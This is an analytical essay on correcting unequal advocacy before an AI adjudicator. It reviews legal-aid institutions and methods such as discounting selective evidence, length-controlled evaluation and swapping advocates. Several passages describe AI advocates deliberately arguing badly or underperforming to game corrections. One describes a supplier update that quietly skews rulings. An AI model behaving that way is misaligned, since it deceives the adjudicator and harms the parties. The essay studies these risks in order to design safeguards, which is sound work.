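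Once larger models stopped being worth the price, Port Sabine could instead spend its money on training its advocate specifically to persuade, hiring people who are good at instructing it, or putting up more measuring stations.

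## Institutions that have tried to even out advocacy

Several institutions have tried to make the sides of a dispute more equal by giving the weaker one money, lawyers or research, or by shifting some of the work to the judge. Some handle disputes involving whole groups, which makes them a closer match for Lowmoor and Port Sabine than the trials with tenants and murder defendants. But nobody assigned the help by lottery, so these cases are better evidence of which inequalities remain after a remedy than of how many verdicts it changes.

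### A shared law office for poorer countries

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can bring complaints against one another under shared rules, and a panel decides them. Members are equal in law, but some have teams of trade lawyers and others have hardly any. To measure the difference, Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009) asked every member about its professional staff, its organisation at home and in Geneva, and its experience of disputes. The resulting index did not correlate strongly with any of the proxies for legal capacity that researchers commonly used, so some older findings about capacity may be about something else.

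*Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (2007), a blog post about the survey of delegations, reports that 88% of respondents attributed the largest members' advantage in disputes to legal capacity, such as experienced officials and money for litigation. Only 48% attributed it to market power.

Capacity also seems to affect which disputes arise. *Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, 2008) examined 1,321 investigations that could lead to antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap. WTO members with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge such duties at the WTO, and other countries were less likely to target them. If the same holds for communities, a capable advocate might protect Lowmoor without appearing at a hearing, because Port Sabine would take more care over where it put its relay.

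A country with little capacity may also have to save it for the biggest cases. Guzman and Simmons found that poor countries tend to complain about rich ones, where winning is worth more, and found no sign that fear of powerful opponents determined their choice. Bown (2005) studied whether countries joined disputes that affected their exports and found that legal capacity and the ability to retaliate both mattered. The two studies asked different questions, so both could be right. Lowmoor might bring the one case it can manage against Port Sabine and put up with lesser trespasses by everyone else.

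The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) has been a shared law office for developing countries since 2001. It gives them free advice and represents them at reduced rates. By the end of 2025, it had helped in 74 disputes, about 20% of all WTO disputes since it opened, and its secondment programme had trained 70 lawyers from 37 countries.

The centre gives poorer countries skilled lawyers, but a government still has to notice that a foreign measure is hurting its exporters and collect the figures to prove it. Enforcement is unequal too, because a winning country may have to enforce the ruling by restricting imports from the loser, which is a weak threat from a small market. The loser can also stall by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals for years. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* reports that it still wasn't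 working in 2025. Lowmoor would be better off in this respect, since the adjudicator enforces its own rulings.

It is less clear whether better lawyers win more cases at the WTO. *Developing Country Success in WTO Disputes* looked only at cases that had reached a panel, took the new legal aid into account, and found that legal capacity did not predict success. The aid may have closed the gap, or countries with few lawyers may bring only their strongest cases, which would give them a respectable win record no matter how badly the shortage hurt them.

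### Research that the tribunal pays for

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal tries to equalise evidence as well as advocacy. Parliament created it in 1975 to inquire into claims by Māori that the Crown had breached the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Since 1985 the Tribunal has been able to examine events as far back as 1840, so many claims depend on old land records and official letters. The Crown produced most of these, and few claimant groups could afford to search them.

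New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal can commission its own research and put the reports on the record, where claimants and the Crown can both use and challenge them. Claimants can get legal aid to pay for lawyers. For claims involving Crown forest land, a trust set up in 1990 uses the interest on forest rents to help pay for research and preparation. The government and Māori organisations each appoint half of its trustees, so neither side controls the money alone.

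An adjudicator that copied this would send an engineer to measure the spill before the hearing and give both communities the readings. That would narrow the gap in evidence, which a borrowed advocate would not. But whoever commissions research also chooses its questions. If the engineer measured only in dry weather and the signal carried furthest in fog, Lowmoor would need its own money to find that out, which is a good reason to fund the claimants' research as well as the tribunal's.

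The treaty's meaning is also heavily disputed, because its English and Māori texts differ over what the chiefs gave up. The 1975 Act authorizes the Tribunal to decide, for the purposes of that Act, what the two texts mean. Historians can establish how people used a word in 1840, which helps a group without many lawyers but doesn't settle what the Crown owes the group's descendants now.

Power over the result remains very unequal. Most of the Tribunal's findings are recommendations, which the government can decline to follow. Claimants usually get redress by negotiating with the Crown, the party they complained about.

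### Making the other side pay

Canadian courts can order a government to pay a First Nation's legal fees in advance, whether or not the First Nation goes on to win. The Supreme Court of Canada established the test for these "advance costs" in *Okanagan* (2003) and applied it to a community with some money of its own in *Anderson v. Alberta* (2022). The applicant must be genuinely unable to afford the case, the case must appear to have merit, and it must raise an issue of public importance that would otherwise go undecided. A judge may still refuse an applicant who meets all three conditions.

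Because of the last condition, advance costs partly counter the repeat player's power to choose which cases produce rules. If the adjudicator paid for a case because other communities needed the answer, Lowmoor could more easily afford to turn down a settlement.

The applicant in *Anderson* was the Beaver Lake Cree Nation, which has about 1,200 members. In 2008 it sued Canada and Alberta for allowing so much industrial development on its traditional lands that its members could no longer live as the treaty had promised. It had spent about $3 million on the case and estimated that the litigation would cost $5 million. It also had more than $3 million it was free to spend, so an appeal court held that it wasn't poor enough to qualify.

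The Supreme Court disagreed with that reasoning. A First Nation can qualify if it needs the money for "pressing needs", and a court should look at those needs from the First Nation's own point of view. A judge might see a skating rink as a luxury, but a community might have put it first because its young people were in crisis. The same principle would matter a great deal in disputes between communities with different values. An adjudicator that judged Lowmoor's budget by Port Sabine's priorities might conclude that Lowmoor could easily pay for an advocate if it gave up its seed library.

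The court still found the evidence about Beaver Lake's finances insufficient and sent the application back for a new hearing. The table compares the first order, described in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2022), with the later arrangement, described in JFK Law's *Court Orders Advance Costs in Decade-Long Litigation over Treaty 6 Rights*.

| Who pays | 2019 order, later overturned | 2024 arrangement |
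|---|---|---|
| Beaver Lake | $300,000 a year | $150,000 a year |
| Alberta | $300,000 a year | $1.5 million a year |
| Canada | $300,000 a year | $2.6 million under a settlement |

Beaver Lake had to go through a long legal fight to get this help. It had asked for advance costs by April 2018 and won the final order in August 2024, after what JFK Law, which represents it, describes as extensive evidence and cross-examination. The judge warned that such applications should not become "a bottomless rabbit hole of financial analyses". Alberta Wilderness Association's *Beaver Lake Cree Nation's Unwavering Challenge of Alberta's Land-Use Approvals Moves Forward* gave 2026 as the expected trial date. Calgary's Business' *Beaver Lake Cree Nation's fight for treaty rights drags on*, an opinion column, put the hearing in 2027 or 2028, about 20 years after the claim began.

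Making the opponent pay can also give it a reason to avoid delay. In The Canadian Press' *Cree want governments to pay court costs up front* (2018), Beaver Lake's lawyer Karey Brooks argued that governments currently gained from delay, but would want the quickest route to a decision if they shared the cost.

An earlier case suggests that sharing the cost isn't enough to keep a trial short. Justice Southin gave the figures in a dissent in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2006). In August 2001, the Tsilhqot'in's lawyers had budgeted no more than $649,180 for a six-month trial. By October 2005, the two governments had paid about $10 million. The trial had lasted 261 days, and the Tsilhqot'in had not finished presenting their case. One monthly bill listed 16 people. But the money did allow the case to reach a decision. In 2014, the Supreme Court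 of Canada declared that the Tsilhqot'in held title to a large part of the land, the first such declaration for any First Nation.

Judges now have to cap the lawyers' rates, their hours and the total award. The award pays only for the "basic level of assistance" that the case needs to proceed, so it doesn't match what governments spend on their own lawyers.

A matching rule would go further by requiring Port Sabine to give Lowmoor a dollar for every dollar Port Sabine spent on its own case. In the contest model, Port Sabine could then never gain an advantage by spending more, and Lowmoor, which has the better case, would keep the 75% chance of winning that it had with equal budgets. But Port Sabine would also have little reason to pay for useful evidence, and it might hide some of its spending, for example by classifying its forty stations as a weather service.

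### How much inequality a fair trial allows

The European Court of Human Rights' *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005) is the best-known ruling on how unequal the two sides in a case may be. It concerns equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other.

McDonald's had sued Helen Steel, a part-time bar worker, and David Morris, an unemployed single father, over a leaflet from a small campaign group, London Greenpeace. The group wasn't a legal entity, so the company sued five individuals, three of whom apologised. British legal aid didn't cover libel. Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations, had occasional free help from lawyers, and otherwise represented themselves. By one estimate, McDonald's spent more than £10 million, or 250 times as much.

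The trial took 313 days and involved about 40,000 pages of documents and 130 witnesses. A daily transcript cost £750, which Steel and Morris couldn't afford. For much of the trial they bought cheaper copies that arrived three weeks after the evidence was given.

The judges tried to compensate by giving Steel and Morris a great deal of latitude. The Court of Appeal also did its own legal research to supplement their arguments and let them raise a defence they had left out at trial. The pair proved that several of the leaflet's statements were true but lost on others, and the appeal court left them owing £36,000 and £40,000.

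The European Court of Human Rights held that the trial had been unfair because, in a case this complicated, neither a helpful judge nor sporadic help from volunteers could replace an experienced lawyer who knew the case. The court thought a lawyer might have won some of the preliminary rulings. It did not have to find that a lawyer would have changed the verdict, because a losing party can lack the opportunity to be heard even when the verdict is correct.

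The court did not require states to spend public money to achieve "total equality of arms". A state may limit legal aid to people who are poor or have a reasonable chance of winning, and it may simplify the procedure instead of paying for lawyers. Whether a party needs a lawyer depends on the stakes, the complexity of the case and the party's ability to represent itself. The court contrasted Steel and Morris with McVicar, an earlier libel defendant who had also gone without legal aid at trial, an inequality the court had accepted. McVicar was an experienced journalist with one main allegation to prove in a trial of just over two weeks, and a specialist solicitor had represented him before the trial and on appeal.

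On this test, a short hearing about two logs might be fair even if Port Sabine had a much better advocate. Lowmoor's claim to receive help would grow stronger as the dispute became more complex, and Port Sabine can make a dispute more complex by filing ten thousand pages. An adjudicator that used the test would therefore have to reapply it during the case. The human rights commission in Strasbourg rejected the first complaint from McDonald's opponents, made before the trial, partly because they seemed to be coping well.

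The ruling is well known, but its effects were limited. Steel and Morris received 35,000 euros between them. The minister Lord Falconer told the House of Lords that the government did not intend "to extend legal aid generally to defamation cases", according to Statewatch's *UK*. In *McGoliath v. David*, a commentary on the case, Lillard called the ruling perhaps a small step towards making the two sides more equal in lawsuits that companies bring to intimidate critics.

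### Judges who do part of the lawyers' work

The judges who helped Steel and Morris worked in a system that expects the parties to run the case. In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the American legal scholar John Langbein argued for putting the judge in charge of finding the facts. Bohlander, in *The German Advantage Revisited*, sets out Langbein's argument and comments on it as a German judge. In Langbein's account, the German judge questions the witnesses and chooses the experts, while the lawyers suggest lines of inquiry and argue about the law. The court holds as many hearings as it needs, so a party surprised at one hearing can respond at the next.

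This should reduce the value of a brilliant performance. Derecho Mercantil España (2012), a Spanish law blog, quotes Langbein's remark that lawyers have little cause for stage fright in a system where a "dress rehearsal" is indistinguishable from an "opening night". If Lowmoor's advocate failed to notice at the first hearing that the logs were an hour apart, it could raise the point at the second.

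Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 that Langbein had too little evidence and had overstated what German judges do. They pointed out that a German court may use only the facts the parties put forward, so it still depends on the quality of their lawyers. They also asked how a judge could know at the outset which issue was decisive. A judge who forms a theory early may steer the witnesses towards it, and the written record could hide this, because the judge dictates it as a summary of the testimony. Experts whom the court relies on too heavily could become "secret judges".

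Bohlander's account of practice in the 1990s supports parts of both arguments. German judges have to warn a party when its case has a crucial gap and give it a chance to fill the gap. Allen had cited rulings that exempted parties with lawyers, but in 1993 Germany's highest civil court held that the duty applied to them too. Judges then had to tell a lawyer more or less explicitly how to repair the case, and an appeal court could send the case back if they didn't. Bohlander reasonably questioned whether judges were doing the lawyers' work.

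A duty like this would help Lowmoor with the clocks, because the adjudicator would have to say that the two logs didn't match and ask whether they used the same time. The duty wouldn't give Lowmoor the readings from the forty stations. German parties have nothing like American discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents, and a court limited to what the parties put forward may never learn that the readings exist. In laboratory tests, questioning by a judge worked best when only one side knew about the hidden fact, but the judge has to be allowed to look for facts the parties haven't raised.

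The comparative evidence doesn't establish that either system is better overall. In *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement*, Spamann found no systematic difference in cost, duration or complexity between common-law countries, such as England, and civil-law countries, such as Germany. Germany and Scandinavia scored higher than the common-law countries on a subjective rating of how well courts enforce contracts, and countries with French-style law scored lower. These are averages over all litigants, so a system could do well on them and still favour the rich. In *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, Cavallini and Cirillo (2022) reject the idea that either system is superior and note that the two have partly converged, with common-law judges now managing cases more actively.

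### The same AI advocate for everyone

A legal aid office cannot give both sides the same lawyer, but a public body could run separate copies of the same AI advocate for Lowmoor and Port Sabine, each with the same training and ability.

In 2025, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar called for AI agents that users control, and for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the big platforms don't own. Pattison and colleagues cite them for the idea that such agents could shift power from companies and institutions to individuals. They draw on Seb Krier's 2025 work for their hope of spreading expert help beyond the wealthy.

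The public body could offer a decent advocate that any community could use or replace with a better one. Lowmoor would then always have an advocate, but Port Sabine could still bring a stronger one, and in Philadelphia the difference between two qualified lawyers mattered a great deal. The public body could instead require communities to use similarly capable advocates, so that Port Sabine could not bring one much stronger than Lowmoor's. It could compare them by having the two advocates argue practice disputes against each other, with each taking both sides in turn.

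Matching prevents Port Sabine from using the advocate it prefers. Pattison and colleagues argue that people entitled to a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an agent of their choice, and that any restriction should address a concrete harm in the least restrictive way available. They were writing about websites that block AI agents, but a hearing is also a service to which a community is entitled. Port Sabine would object that giving Lowmoor a better advocate is less restrictive than giving Port Sabine a worse one. This objection is strong as long as somebody can supply the better advocate.

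Even a perfectly enforced rule would equalise only the model. The public body could also give each copy the same computing budget, so that Port Sabine's advocate couldn't write sixteen drafts while Lowmoor's wrote one. But Port Sabine could rehearse on its own computers with hundreds of copies of a similar model, then include the winning argument in the official advocate's instructions. The limit wouldn't cover this preparation, where much of the advantage arises.

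Evidence would remain unequal for the same reasons it does with human lawyers. If anything, this inequality would matter more, because Port Sabine would spend the money it used to spend on argument on measuring stations instead.

An advocate also depends on what its client tells it. Lowmoor's radio operator may remember that the voices at night were reading out the names of ships, but have written only "talk" in the notebook because the names meant nothing to her. A good interview might bring this out. It would also reduce the advantage of clients who know how to write instructions, as Anthropic's interviews with its employees may have done. But a community that has declined all outside broadcasts may reasonably not want to confide in a machine that also works for the city. The provider would have to keep the two copies' files strictly separate, which a law firm representing both sides could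 hardly do.

The copies may not be equally good at both cases, either, because models argue better for positions they already favour.

Copies also overlook the same things. Suppose any of ten communities could raise a new reading of "interfere" that would protect them all, and each community's advocate has a 50% chance of thinking of it. The chance that at least one advocate thinks of it is 99.9% (1 − 0.5^10) if the ten are independent, but only 50% if they are copies that always succeed or fail together. Real copies would differ somewhat because their clients and files would differ, but the adjudicator would still hear fewer distinct arguments about its rules. If the adjudicator ran on the same model, it would also be less likely to notice what the advocates had missed.

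### Who supplies the common advocate

The supplier of a common advocate would affect every case, while a rich community's advocate affects only the cases that community is involved in. The supplier could see each side's confidential instructions, including the least each would accept in a settlement. It could also change how well the advocate argued for one kind of claim, perhaps unintentionally, since one update to an AI judge changed the results of 11 of 99 consumer complaints.

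Suppose an update makes the advocate slightly worse at arguing for privacy, so that communities seeking it win 46% of evenly balanced disputes instead of 50%. Over 1,000 disputes, that changes about 40 results. An auditor who compared the two sides' advocates would find them identical, so the change would have to be detected from the results. A standard statistical test would need about 1,200 such disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and by then the early rulings would have become precedents. Port Sabine is more likely than Lowmoor to have an AI industry, and might even supply the advocate.

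Older institutions have faced milder versions of this problem. Two countries that the ACWL serves may be on opposite sides of a dispute, so it keeps a roster of outside lawyers who can represent one of them. Under the Canadian orders, a court controls the budget, but the First Nation keeps its own lawyers even though its opponent pays them. The New Zealand forest trust divides control over the money between the two sides.

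A similar arrangement for AI would give each community the same credit to spend on any of several independent advocates, all tested by outside inspectors. No single supplier could then influence every case, and ten communities would be less likely to miss the same argument. However, this would lose some of the equality that identical copies were supposed to provide, because Port Sabine would be better at choosing an advocate. The inspectors could reduce that advantage by publishing how often each advocate won practice disputes with the evidence held equal, though Lowmoor would still have to trust the inspectors.

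## Ways an adjudicator could correct for the advocate

Giving communities equal advocates would still leave gaps between them in evidence and preparation, so an adjudicator might also try to correct for unequal advocacy when it decides. It could discount evidence that a party has hand-picked, remove the effect of writing style, switch the advocates and decide again, write both sides' arguments itself, or require more proof from one side.

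### Discounting for the search

Suppose Port Sabine says the stray speech came from passing ships, not its relay. Its stations have a record of each night, and some of the records fit that story. A record fits 60% of the time if the story is true and 40% if it is false, so each one that fits has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The adjudicator lets each side submit ten records, and Port Sabine submits ten that fit.

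If Port Sabine looked at only those ten records, and the nights were independent, their likelihood ratios of 1.5 multiply to 1.5^10, or about 58, which would take an adjudicator from even odds to 98% sure of the story. But if Port Sabine chose the ten from 100 records, it could expect about 60 to fit if the story is true and about 40 if it is false. It was practically certain to find ten either way, so their combined ratio is about 1 and the adjudicator should stay at 50%.

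| Records searched to find the ten | Likelihood ratio of the ten | Adjudicator's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 98% |
| 15 | 12 | 92% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 78% |
| 30 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 50% |

Each ratio is the chance of finding at least ten fitting records if the story is true, divided by the chance if it is false. The adjudicator needs to know how many records Port Sabine searched and how it chose among them, but not how good its advocate is. Two advocates of different skill who submit the same ten records from the same search get the same discount.

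The discount keeps the adjudicator from being misled, but it also wastes information. If Port Sabine submitted all 100 records and 60 of them fitted, the 40 that did not would cancel 40 of those that did, leaving a ratio of 1.5^20, or more than 3,000. An honest city would therefore want to submit everything, or to choose its ten nights before looking at the records.

People discount evidence in this way, but not enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender saw several pieces of evidence and could show a receiver only one or three of them. The sender wanted the receiver to guess high, and the receiver wanted to guess correctly. Receivers knew whether the sender had chosen from a small pool, from ten pieces or from 50. They became more sceptical as the pool grew, but their guesses were still too high. An AI adjudicator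 could calculate the discount more accurately if it knew the size of the pool.

A party has reason to hide how many records it searched. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who can run extra experiments that the receiver learns about only if the sender discloses the results. Port Sabine could likewise search 100 records and say it had searched only ten.

General suspicion is a poor substitute for knowing how much data each community has. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) analyses a receiver who doesn't know how much data the sender started with. A sender with a large dataset and a bad case can drop unfavourable observations until what remains looks like a small, honest dataset. The receiver then has to be wary of every small dataset, including the honest ones. Compared with full information, this hurts senders with little data and benefits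 those with large datasets. A sceptical adjudicator could therefore harm Lowmoor, whose notebook would look just like a dataset Port Sabine had trimmed. The problem disappears in Gao's model when the receiver knows how much data the sender has.

A register of searches might not be enough. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) cites an earlier finding that registers of clinical trials can't solve the problem of selective reporting, even though they make public the decision to run a trial. In the paper's own model, a trial can be inconclusive, so a company with a bad result can pretend to have found nothing. A database of results works better in theory because a company that really found nothing can prove it. For the communities, this would mean sending every reading to the adjudicator as the instrument takes it.

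Lowmoor could also question Port Sabine about what it left out. But Fluet and Lanzi found in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* that cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes a court's decisions worse. In their model, the questioner tries to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something. A skilled questioner might create that impression about an honest opponent, so questioning could also favor the better advocate.

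Even with a perfect record of the search, the discount can't supply evidence that Lowmoor never gathered. It can reduce the weight of Port Sabine's ten records to nothing, but Lowmoor would still have only its notebook and may lose if it has to prove its complaint.

### Removing the effect of style

Developers who use AI judges to rank chatbots already correct for one aspect of presentation, the length of an answer. AlpacaEval tests how well chatbots follow instructions by having a GPT-4 model compare each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge tends to prefer longer answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what its preferences would have been if both answers had been the same length.

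They first fitted this formula to the judge's past decisions:

chance that the chatbot wins = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ)

Here θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the typical size of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the chance of winning.

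The correction removed most of the effect of length. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers.

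Human voters respond to style too. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that turns the votes into ratings:

chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B = logistic(A's strength − B's strength + γ × style difference)

The style difference covers length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length measure is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 500 words against 520 counts as a small gap and 20 against 40 as a large one. Length had by far the largest effect. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B substantially.

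An adjudicator could estimate the same kind of formula from its own rulings, using features such as length, fluency and the number of separate points. But the method fails when good writing is correlated with good reasoning. Suppose that half of all arguments are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones are clearly written but only 20% of the unsound ones are. Suppose also that the adjudicator rules only on soundness, with sound arguments winning 80% of the time and unsound ones 20%. Clear arguments will then win 68% of the time and unclear ones 32%, although clarity had no influence on any decision.

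A formula that includes clarity but has no measure of soundness will attribute the gap to clarity. Removing the supposed bias would cut a sound, clear argument's chance of winning from 80% to 65% and raise an unsound, unclear argument's chance from 20% to 35%. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and their data can't separate the two effects. Arena's *sentiment control*, which extends the method to the emotional tone of answers, has the same limitation.

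The formula can also fail when an advocate never varies its style. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from every model, a condition that AlpacaEval doesn't check. If Port Sabine's advocate always writes clearly and Lowmoor's never does, a 76% win rate for Port Sabine could come entirely from style or entirely from reasoning, and no calculation on those cases could distinguish the two explanations. Lowmoor might also appear only once, which is too little data to estimate anything about its advocate.

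Controlled experiments like the one by Hwang and colleagues avoid some of these problems because they change only the wording. An adjudicator could also control the wording by rewriting both sides' submissions in the same plain style before deciding. But Port Sabine's comparison with a lighthouse is part of its argument about what the rule means, so a rewrite could not remove the comparison without removing some of the argument.

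It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Agreement with human votes is weak evidence of accuracy when the voters also respond to style. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of quality. A better test for an adjudicator would be whether the correction produces more correct verdicts in factual disputes with known answers.

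### Swapping the advocates

The adjudicator could leave style alone and swap the advocates. It would first hear Port Sabine's advocate argue for Port Sabine and Lowmoor's for Lowmoor. Then a fresh copy of the adjudicator, with no memory of the first hearing, would hear the same case with the advocates on opposite sides. If the same advocate wins both times, advocacy probably decided the case; if the same community wins both times, it probably did not.

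Debate ratings show how the two hearings could also correct for unequal advocates. Suppose Lowmoor is in the right, which is worth 100 rating points, but Port Sabine's advocate is 200 points better. Lowmoor is then 100 points behind in the first hearing, with a 36% chance of winning. When the advocates swap sides for the second, it is 300 points ahead, with an 85% chance. Its average lead is 100 points, which corresponds to the 64% chance it would have with equal advocates. The adjudicator doesn't need to know how skilled either advocate is, because the skill gap helps each community once and cancels out.

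Suttle and Lillis did not swap advocates to correct individual verdicts, but their win rates suggest how often a swap might change the verdict in a hard case. Depending on the judge, roughly 16% to 40% of verdicts would change with the average pair of advocates, and 26% to about 80% with the most unequal pairs. Judges also change their answers at random or when the order of arguments changes, so the adjudicator would have to repeat each hearing several times.

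Port Sabine's advocate has no reason to argue well for Lowmoor in the second hearing. If it argues only as well as Lowmoor's own advocate does there, Lowmoor's average lead falls from 100 points to zero, and its corrected chance is 50%. If it argues 200 points worse than that, Lowmoor's corrected chance is 36%, the same as without correction. The adjudicator could run the advocates itself without telling them who hired them, but Port Sabine could still train its advocate to argue badly for communities that want to be left alone.

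Swapping also requires both advocates to work from the same file. Port Sabine would have to share its confidential instructions with an advocate arguing against it, or keep them out of the test. A verdict that stays the same after the swap may still be wrong if the file contains only the readings Port Sabine chose, or if neither advocate notices that the two logs are an hour apart.

### Writing both cases itself

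The adjudicator could avoid relying on a reluctant advocate by having one copy of itself write the best case for Lowmoor and another write the best case for Port Sabine. Both copies would work from the same facts and write their cases before reading anything from the communities' advocates. The adjudicator would then add any points the advocates had raised that the copies had missed, and decide between the two cases.

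Having the adjudicator write both communities' cases would help most when an advocate overlooks an argument available in the file. An adjudicator that wrote Lowmoor's case carefully might notice that one log uses summer time. But Suttle and Lillis found that giving a weak advocate the real lawyers' arguments helped it only a little. Having the same model write both cases should reduce differences in skill more than supplying a list of points would.

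The parties would need to see the drafts. Suttle and Lillis cite the legal scholar Peter Cane, who says a fair hearing includes a decision based only on material the parties could answer, and reasons that address their arguments. Before ruling against Port Sabine on an argument that Lowmoor never made, the adjudicator should give Port Sabine a chance to reply.

A larger problem is that the adjudicator's own preferences could shape both cases. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, a judge that favoured the same party whoever argued for it was probably following its own view of the case. Only six of the 13 parties that Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured had won in the real court, compared with six of 12 for Gemini 3 Pro and five of 11 for GPT-5.1. Human judges had disagreed on these cases, so the models weren't necessarily wrong, but their views matched the courts' decisions no more often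 than a coin toss would have.

Because models argue better for positions they already favour, an adjudicator that favoured open communication might write a strong case for Port Sabine and a polite but weak one for Lowmoor. It might describe Lowmoor's refusal of broadcasts as fear of outsiders, while Lowmoor would say it wanted to keep its evenings for its own songs. Lowmoor's own account is therefore part of the evidence about what it loses from the interference.

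### Moving the burden of proof

The adjudicator could also change what the parties have to prove. A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is too weak, and a presumption gives one side an advantage before the hearing starts. In the contest model, where odds multiply, a presumption can exactly cancel a spending advantage. Suppose being right is worth 3 to 1 and the adjudicator considers starting at 3 to 1 in Lowmoor's favour.

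| Port Sabine's spending | Presumption for Lowmoor | Confidence in Lowmoor when it is right | Confidence in Lowmoor when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to Lowmoor's | None | 75% | 25% |
| 3 times Lowmoor's | None | 50% | 10% |
| 3 times Lowmoor's | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Equal to Lowmoor's | 3 to 1 | 90% | 50% |

The third row matches the first, so the right presumption restores the result of equal spending. If the adjudicator wrongly assumes that Port Sabine has outspent its opponent, as in the last row, Lowmoor has an even chance of winning when it is in the wrong. The adjudicator would therefore have to measure the effect of unequal spending in each case, and the contest model's formula for that effect is only one of several plausible ones.

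A presumption for the poorer community would also give rich communities a reason to look poor. Port Sabine could pay a small fishing village to bring test cases on its behalf. And a general presumption would help poor communities even in cases that their poverty may not have affected, such as a dispute only about the timing of two logs.

A narrower rule would place the burden of proof on whoever controls the evidence. Lowmoor would have to show that it heard speech at night, and Port Sabine would then have to show that its relay wasn't the source. If Port Sabine had readings and withheld them, the adjudicator would assume they were unfavourable, as the sophisticated decision-maker does in Milgrom and Roberts's model. The rule addresses the gap in evidence directly, but it works only if the adjudicator knows the readings exist.

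Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, give a reason to be especially careful with parties that know a lot. They find that documents and other hard evidence can mislead when a litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value. Port Sabine knows much more about its relay than any one reading reveals, so its choice to submit a particular reading may be as informative as the reading itself.

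When the dispute is over what a rule means, a presumption settles part of that meaning rather than correcting an error. "When in doubt, protect the community that declined the signal" favours Lowmoor. The communities could legitimately adopt that presumption when they write the rules. But if the adjudicator adopts it during the case because Lowmoor has a weak advocate, it has changed the rule to compensate for how well one side argued.

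### How parties would respond

A correction changes what parties can gain by investigating and arguing well. Dahm and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a model of a company that tests its product and may hide a bad result. Stricter inspections and fines reduce hiding, but they also make the company less likely to test at all. A company that doesn't test has no bad result to hide, and the public becomes more confident in its product when inspectors find no concealed evidence.

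Port Sabine might likewise decide not to build measuring stations if it had to submit every reading. Dahm and colleagues give an example where allowing some concealment is better than either leaving disclosure voluntary or enforcing it perfectly, because perfect enforcement would stop research in one market. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* finds another possible drawback of mandatory disclosure. When nobody can see how much research a party does, the party may do extra research to prove its honesty and then disclose everything. That extra research can benefit society, and a disclosure rule can remove the reason to do it.

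These results don't rule out discounting for search, but they suggest that the adjudicator should reward complete records and reimburse some of the cost of collecting them, so that Port Sabine isn't better off knowing nothing. If the adjudicator sends its own instruments, it also depends less on Port Sabine's willingness to investigate.

Parties could also hide how skilled they are. To test whether their length correction could be gamed, Dubois and colleagues cut a chatbot's weaker answers to a few characters. The formula then treated the short length as the cause of the poor results and estimated that the chatbot would do much better at normal length. The chatbot's win rate was 3.7% without the length correction, 25.9% with a simple version of it, and 12.2% after they added protection against this trick. Port Sabine's advocate could similarly write badly in cases it expected to lose, and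 so get a more generous correction in the others.

A correction based on the advocate's identity is even easier to avoid, because Port Sabine could use its best system to write the argument and have a weaker advocate submit it. Such a correction can also attribute wins to an advocate's skill when they were due to the merits of its cases. Suppose two advocates each win 75% of their cases, one by persuading the adjudicator and the other by telling clients with weak complaints to settle. Marking down the second would penalize it for bringing good cases. Swapping advocates can distinguish the two, because the case stays the same.

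The same difficulty arises within a single case. If Port Sabine's advocate spots a real error in Lowmoor's log, the argument is skilled, but the error is still a reason to doubt the log. An adjudicator that gives the error less weight because of who found it becomes less accurate. The discount for search avoids this because it adjusts for how a party selected its evidence and doesn't reduce the weight of a valid argument.

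### Whether it needs advocates at all

A far more capable adjudicator might not need anyone to argue about the facts. It could notice the clocks itself, calculate how radio waves travel over the hills, and send instruments to both communities. It could also log its own searches, which would weaken Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for partisans. Neither community would then gain much by hiring a better advocate.

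The communities would still have information that the adjudicator lacks, however capable it was. For example, only Lowmoor's radio operator remembers that the voices were reading out the names of ships, and Port Sabine's engineers may be the only people who know that somebody tested a second transmitter in the spring. The communities also have a reason to look for mistakes that the adjudicator would not suspect in its own work. Suttle and Lillis note that the principle of hearing both sides was originally concerned with getting the right answer as well as with fairness to the parties.

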